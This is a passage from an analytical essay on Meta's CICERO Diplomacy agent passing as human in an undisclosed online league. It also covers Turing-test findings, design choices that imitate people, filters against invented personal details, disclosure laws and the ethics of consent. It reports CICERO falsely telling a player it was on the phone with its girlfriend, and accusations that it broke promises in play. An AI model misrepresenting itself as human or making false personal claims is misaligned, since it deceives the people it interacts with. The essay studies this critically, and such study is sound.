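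People who know they are judging a Turing test behave differently from Diplomacy players. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) recruited 284 people for text conversations of up to five minutes. Each judge talked to a human and an AI system at the same time, knowing that one was a machine, and then chose the one they thought was human. Judges were most accurate when they said something bizarre to see how the others would react, or typed commands such as an instruction to ignore previous instructions. Few people would try either tactic on an ally during a Diplomacy game.

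Jones and Bergen also tested ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, and judges mistook it for the human only 23% of the time. Because the judges could usually spot a crude machine, their failure to spot a better one is informative. FAIR does not report a similar check, such as entering a crude chatbot in the league to see whether anyone would object. If an unfinished CICERO did play in the ten earlier league games, the players' reactions to it would have been a useful comparison, but the published account does not describe them. Without such a comparison, it is hard to tell how much of CICERO's success in passing as human was due to its messages and how much to players not thinking about whether an opponent was a machine.

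Judges in the open test knew that one participant was a machine. The best system was OpenAI's GPT-4.5 when Jones and Bergen instructed it to write like an introverted young person who used slang. Judges picked it as the human in 73% of its conversations, more often than they picked the real person. Without those instructions, the figure fell to 36%. Researchers can therefore test whether a machine passes as human without hiding its presence, provided they do not reveal which participant it is. FAIR could have run such a test openly in 2022, although CICERO would probably have failed it.

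## Passing as human: silence, imitation and false claims

An AI can pass as human without anybody telling a lie. Its makers may keep quiet about what it is, which leaves people with whatever they already assume. They may also build it to write and behave as people do, which gives people reasons to go on assuming it. Or the AI may state or imply something new and untrue that could be true only of a person, such as having a job or a headache. FAIR kept quiet about CICERO and built it to imitate people, and in at least one game CICERO also made a false claim of this kind.

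### Silence

Silence is easier to defend than imitation or false claims, because players in an anonymous league don't have to tell one another who they are. But how much silence misleads people depends on what they assume when they aren't told. The league's players had good reason to assume that an opponent who wrote to them was human, so entering CICERO without disclosing that it was an AI came close to implying that it was human.

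Silence also conceals a bot only until someone asks whether it is one. No player is known to have voiced a suspicion during a game, so CICERO probably never had to answer that question. It would very likely have said no, because FAIR had trained it to reply as the people in old games would have. In the supplement, Bakhtin and colleagues do not mention a plan for handling the question.

### Imitation

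Much of CICERO's human manner was a by-product of training its language model on people's messages. FAIR steered the model towards writing like better players by labelling each training example with a player rating on a five-step scale, then running CICERO at the top step. For the first message of a game, FAIR also inserted two greetings by Diplomacy experts into the model's record of the conversation as examples of style. People who compared 121 pairs of messages preferred the ones written with this help 73% of the time. An agent would need these skills even among players who knew it was an AI, since few people want an ally whose messages are hard to follow.

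Bakhtin and colleagues warn that "an unnatural cadence of messages may reveal the agent's status as a non-human". They list this among the risks of writing too often, along with the model drifting into nonsense. FAIR trained a scheduling program on old games to predict whether a person would write to each of the other players and, if so, how long they would wait first.

In live games FAIR used the scheduler only to decide whether to send a message. The records of old games did not show when turns began and ended, and the scheduler often seemed to plan messages too close to the deadline or after it. CICERO instead sent each message after 15 seconds, or once it had planned and written the message if that took longer. Writing a message took 10 to 30 seconds, so the gaps would still have varied. FAIR had built a model of human timing but set most of it aside to get messages out in time, which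 suggests that disguise was not its main concern.

Other parts of the design were unlike a human player. FAIR ran each of CICERO's six conversations on its own machine, so it could write to everyone at once while its opponents had to choose whom to answer. CICERO also tried to send every player a message at the start of each turn in the first two game-years. FAIR designed it this way because strong players talk a lot. The top 5% on webDiplomacy sent almost two and a half times as many messages per turn as the average player. Someone who received this many messages from CICERO might have taken it for an unusually keen human.

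The model also tended to invent personal details. People in the old games had mentioned where they lived, games they had played before and trouble with the website, and the model imitated them even though it had no such facts to report. FAIR looked through games that CICERO played against itself, collected roughly 100 words and phrases from messages with this kind of error, and blocked any draft message that contained one of them. The supplement's examples are "timezone", "previous game" and "internet".

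Bakhtin and colleagues present this filter as a way to reduce made-up statements and do not mention detection. It stopped 10 drafts in a random sample of 1,330 from the first 15 official games against people. Every message CICERO sent in the league began as a draft, so at that rate the filter would have stopped at least 40 drafts in all, or about one a game.

The filter probably also helped CICERO pass as human. An opponent who wrote that it was late in London and later that it was early in Chicago would have looked odd. But the filter also kept CICERO from claiming to live anywhere, which spared players some false statements about who they were dealing with. A filter against word-for-word repetition may have done more to disguise CICERO, since it stopped 51 drafts in the sample and exact repetition is a familiar sign of a bot. FAIR's stated reason for this filter was again the quality of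 the messages.

### The girlfriend message

A list of blocked words could not catch every false claim. During one game, CICERO's computers went down for ten minutes. When it came back, another player asked where it had been, and CICERO answered, "I am on the phone with my gf".

The story goes back to a Twitter post by Emily Dinan, a FAIR researcher who co-wrote the CICERO article. The post's identification number, which encodes the time, dates it to 22 November 2022, the day *Science* published the article. Dinan wrote that CICERO, playing France, "explains its absence (lol)". She evidently made the message public as a joke.

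Nobody has established that the girlfriend message came from one of the 40 league games. In *AI Deception*, a survey of AI systems that mislead people, Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023) reproduce the exchange alongside two others. They trace those two to a numbered game in the data Meta released, in which CICERO also played France, but they cite only Dinan for the girlfriend message. They would presumably have said so if it were in that game's transcript. It could have come from another league game, or from a game CICERO played against people during development.

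The message deceived no one if the other player was a colleague who knew about CICERO, but if the player was one of the 82, the message misrepresented CICERO to someone who had not agreed to be in an experiment. Ten minutes is two full rounds of negotiation in the blitz format, long enough for an ally to wonder what had happened.

Park and colleagues called the message a "bald-faced lie" in 2023. The Conversation's *AI systems have learned how to deceive humans*, an article for general readers on the same findings, said that CICERO had "pretended to be a human with a girlfriend". In the version that the journal *Patterns* published in May 2024, Park and colleagues dropped "bald-faced" and attributed the report to a Meta researcher's post on social media. They still suggested that the lie may have helped CICERO by making the other player trust it more as a human in a relationship. That is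 possible, but they offer no evidence of what the player thought, and a player who asks where an opponent has been probably already believes the opponent is human.

The message was false, but "pretended" implies more planning than CICERO's design allows. Its planning program chose moves and had no goal of seeming to have a girlfriend. When asked about an absence, the language model produced the sort of excuse that people give. This makes FAIR's responsibility clearer, because the team knew that the model made up personal details and entered CICERO in games where players might ask for them. A program that imitates people will make false claims when someone asks it a personal question, unless its makers have prepared another answer. "Sorry, I lost my connection" would have been close to the truth, and FAIR could have had CICERO send it after every breakdown.

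Park and colleagues define deception as systematically causing false beliefs in pursuit of something other than the truth. One excuse about a phone call fits that definition poorly, but FAIR's silence fits it better because it kept a whole league mistaken about one of its players for eight weeks for the sake of a test. Yet Park and colleagues mostly criticize CICERO for breaking promises in play. They suggest that an ethics board could have improved the project by asking whether FAIR should have chosen a more cooperative game, but they do not raise the players' consent.

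A separate dispute concerns whether CICERO lied about its moves. Park and colleagues accuse it of planning betrayals in advance. The team had denied this on Reddit, where MetaAI_Official wrote that CICERO "does not intentionally lie" and Andrew Goff added that it "lied" only by accident, when it later changed its plans.

Meta's reply to the *Patterns* article did not address these points. Ahmed (2024), in *AI systems are already deceiving us*, reported for the news agency AFP that Meta did not contest the claim about CICERO's deceptions. The company called CICERO "purely a research project", trained only to play Diplomacy, and said it had no plans to use the research in its products. Research on people carries duties to them that an ordinary game does not, and Meta's answer does not address those duties, though it is a fair response to concerns about future uses of the technology.

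### The case for a duty to disclose

The philosopher Daniel Dennett made the best-known argument against machines that pass as human in *The Problem With Counterfeit People*, an essay in The Atlantic in May 2023. People can hardly help treating anything that talks sensibly as a person with beliefs and wishes, and AI lets anyone exploit that habit easily. Dennett argued that once people cannot tell whom they are dealing with, they lose the trust that markets and democracy depend on, much as forged banknotes make people doubt real ones. He wanted governments to outlaw both making counterfeit people and passing them on, with severe penalties. He also proposed marks that devices could detect, like the patterns on banknotes that stop photocopiers from copying them.

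Read strictly, this would make the CICERO experiment wrong even if every player enjoyed the game. Forgery is a crime because it damages trust in money, even though a shopkeeper who takes one forged note may hardly notice the loss. Similarly, members of webDiplomacy now know that an anonymous opponent they chatted with may have been a program, and they have some reason to wonder about the next one.

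The analogy is weaker for a test that its makers end and then disclose. A forger needs the counterfeit note to stay in circulation, whereas FAIR told the players and published the results. Dennett was also worried about scale, and one agent in 40 board games adds very little to the problem. A society that wants to guard against counterfeit people needs to know how easily they pass as human. This is a good argument for running such tests, but it does not explain why participants should not be asked for consent first.

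A more personal reason to disclose is that people give an ally some patience and loyalty, and may mind having given them to a machine. *Navigating the design of simulated exercising peers*, a 2025 study in which people helped to design virtual workout partners, found worry about deception in three of its four groups. It warns that users who discover that a teammate or challenger is an AI could feel tricked, unfairly treated or set to work on something meaningless. The participants were discussing a design and had not just found out that a partner was artificial, so this is evidence of what people expect to mind. The one CICERO opponent who has given a clear public account of the games sounded quite relaxed about having played an AI.

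Park and colleagues recommend "bot-or-not" laws, under which companies would have to tell customers when they are talking to a chatbot, and chatbots would have to introduce themselves as AI. As an example of what such laws could prevent, they cite a mental-health provider that used a language model to offer counselling without making this clear. People who seek counselling are vulnerable and have much more at stake in who answers them than Diplomacy players do, so a single rule may not suit both.

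### Exceptions for games and research

Many games already include computer opponents, and players don't need a warning before each one. An exception to disclosure makes sense where players expect machines or have agreed not to be told, but it makes less sense in a league where they expect to play people.

The case for a research exception is that some questions can't be answered if people know they are dealing with a machine. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* found that informed players lied to CICERO more often than to one another, so a rule that made every bot identify itself would have prevented FAIR from measuring how CICERO performs when players don't treat it differently. This supports withholding which player is the machine, but not making false statements about girlfriends, which FAIR did not need for any measurement.

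An agent that must conceal that it is a bot without lying has the most difficulty with direct questions. It can refuse to answer, but if humans always say "no", the refusal reveals that it is a bot. League organisers could solve this by forbidding all players to answer questions about who or what they are. Such a rule would inconvenience players little in anonymous games. It would also draw attention to the possibility of a bot, so it would work best in a study whose participants had already agreed to that possibility.

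### What the law would have required

Of the following laws, only California's SB 1001, passed in 2018, was in force when CICERO played. Bakhtin and colleagues cite it in the supplement as a guard against the misuse of persuasive agents, immediately before they explain why FAIR did not disclose its own agent. SB 1001 covers bots that hide what they are in order to deceive people into a purchase or sale, or to influence a vote. CICERO did neither, so not disclosing it did not conflict with the law.

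| Law | In force | Whom it protects | Disclosure in a CICERO-like study |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1001 | July 2019 | People whom a hidden bot tries to sell to or whose votes it tries to influence | Not required |
| Utah's AI disclosure law, as amended in 2025 | May 2025 | Mainly customers who clearly ask whether they are dealing with AI | Not required |
| Maine's chatbot law | September 2025 | Consumers in trade and commerce | Not required |
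| New York's AI companion law | November 2025 | Users of companion chatbots | Not required |
| California SB 243 | January 2026 | Users of companion chatbots | Not required |
| Washington HB 2225 | January 2027 | Users of companion chatbots | Not required |
| EU AI Act, Article 50(1) | August 2026 | Anyone who deals directly with an AI system | Probably not for pure research; probably yes for a product test |

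The American laws do not reach CICERO because they were written for sales, elections and companionship. webDiplomacy's players were not buying anything from Meta, and CICERO could not keep up a friendship from one anonymous game to the next. Utah's law comes closest to distinguishing silence from false claims, since in ordinary sales it lets a business keep quiet about using AI until a customer asks.

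SB 243 covers only companion chatbots, so it would not apply to CICERO, but its disclosure rule otherwise fits the case well. The operator must give notice when a reasonable person would be misled into thinking that the chatbot is human, and FAIR was counting on players to believe that CICERO was human. The law also exempts video game bots that can discuss only the game. CICERO might not have met that condition, because it mentioned a girlfriend.

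The EU's rule is much broader. Article 50(1) of the AI Act requires providers to design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people are told they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. They must be told by the first interaction at the latest, so telling them after the study would be too late. The duty applies from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a package of changes, the "digital omnibus", that would delay the Act's rules on high-risk systems and give some providers longer to mark AI-generated content, but would not delay this duty.

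A study like CICERO would probably be exempt from this duty even if it had players in Europe. Article 2(6) excludes systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. Meta described CICERO as purely a research project, with no use planned in its products, which would support a claim to this exemption.

A company testing a future product would have a weaker claim to exemption. Article 2(8) excludes research and testing before a system reaches the market, but not tests in real-world conditions, such as games in a public league with unsuspecting players. The company would probably have to disclose its AI player, although it could argue that a system still under test has not yet been put into service. The Act generally requires informed consent from the people involved in real-world tests of high-risk systems, such as software that sorts job applicants, but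 an agent that plays a board game is not a high-risk system.

Researchers who repeated the experiment today would probably start from a commercial model instead of training their own. They might not be able to rely on the exclusion in Article 2(6), because recital 25 of the Act limits it to systems developed specifically for research and leaves other AI systems used in research under the Act's rules. Recitals guide interpretation but are not binding by themselves. Under the same recital, all research should follow recognised ethical and professional standards, so even a team that owed its players no disclosure under Article 50 would still have to address their consent.
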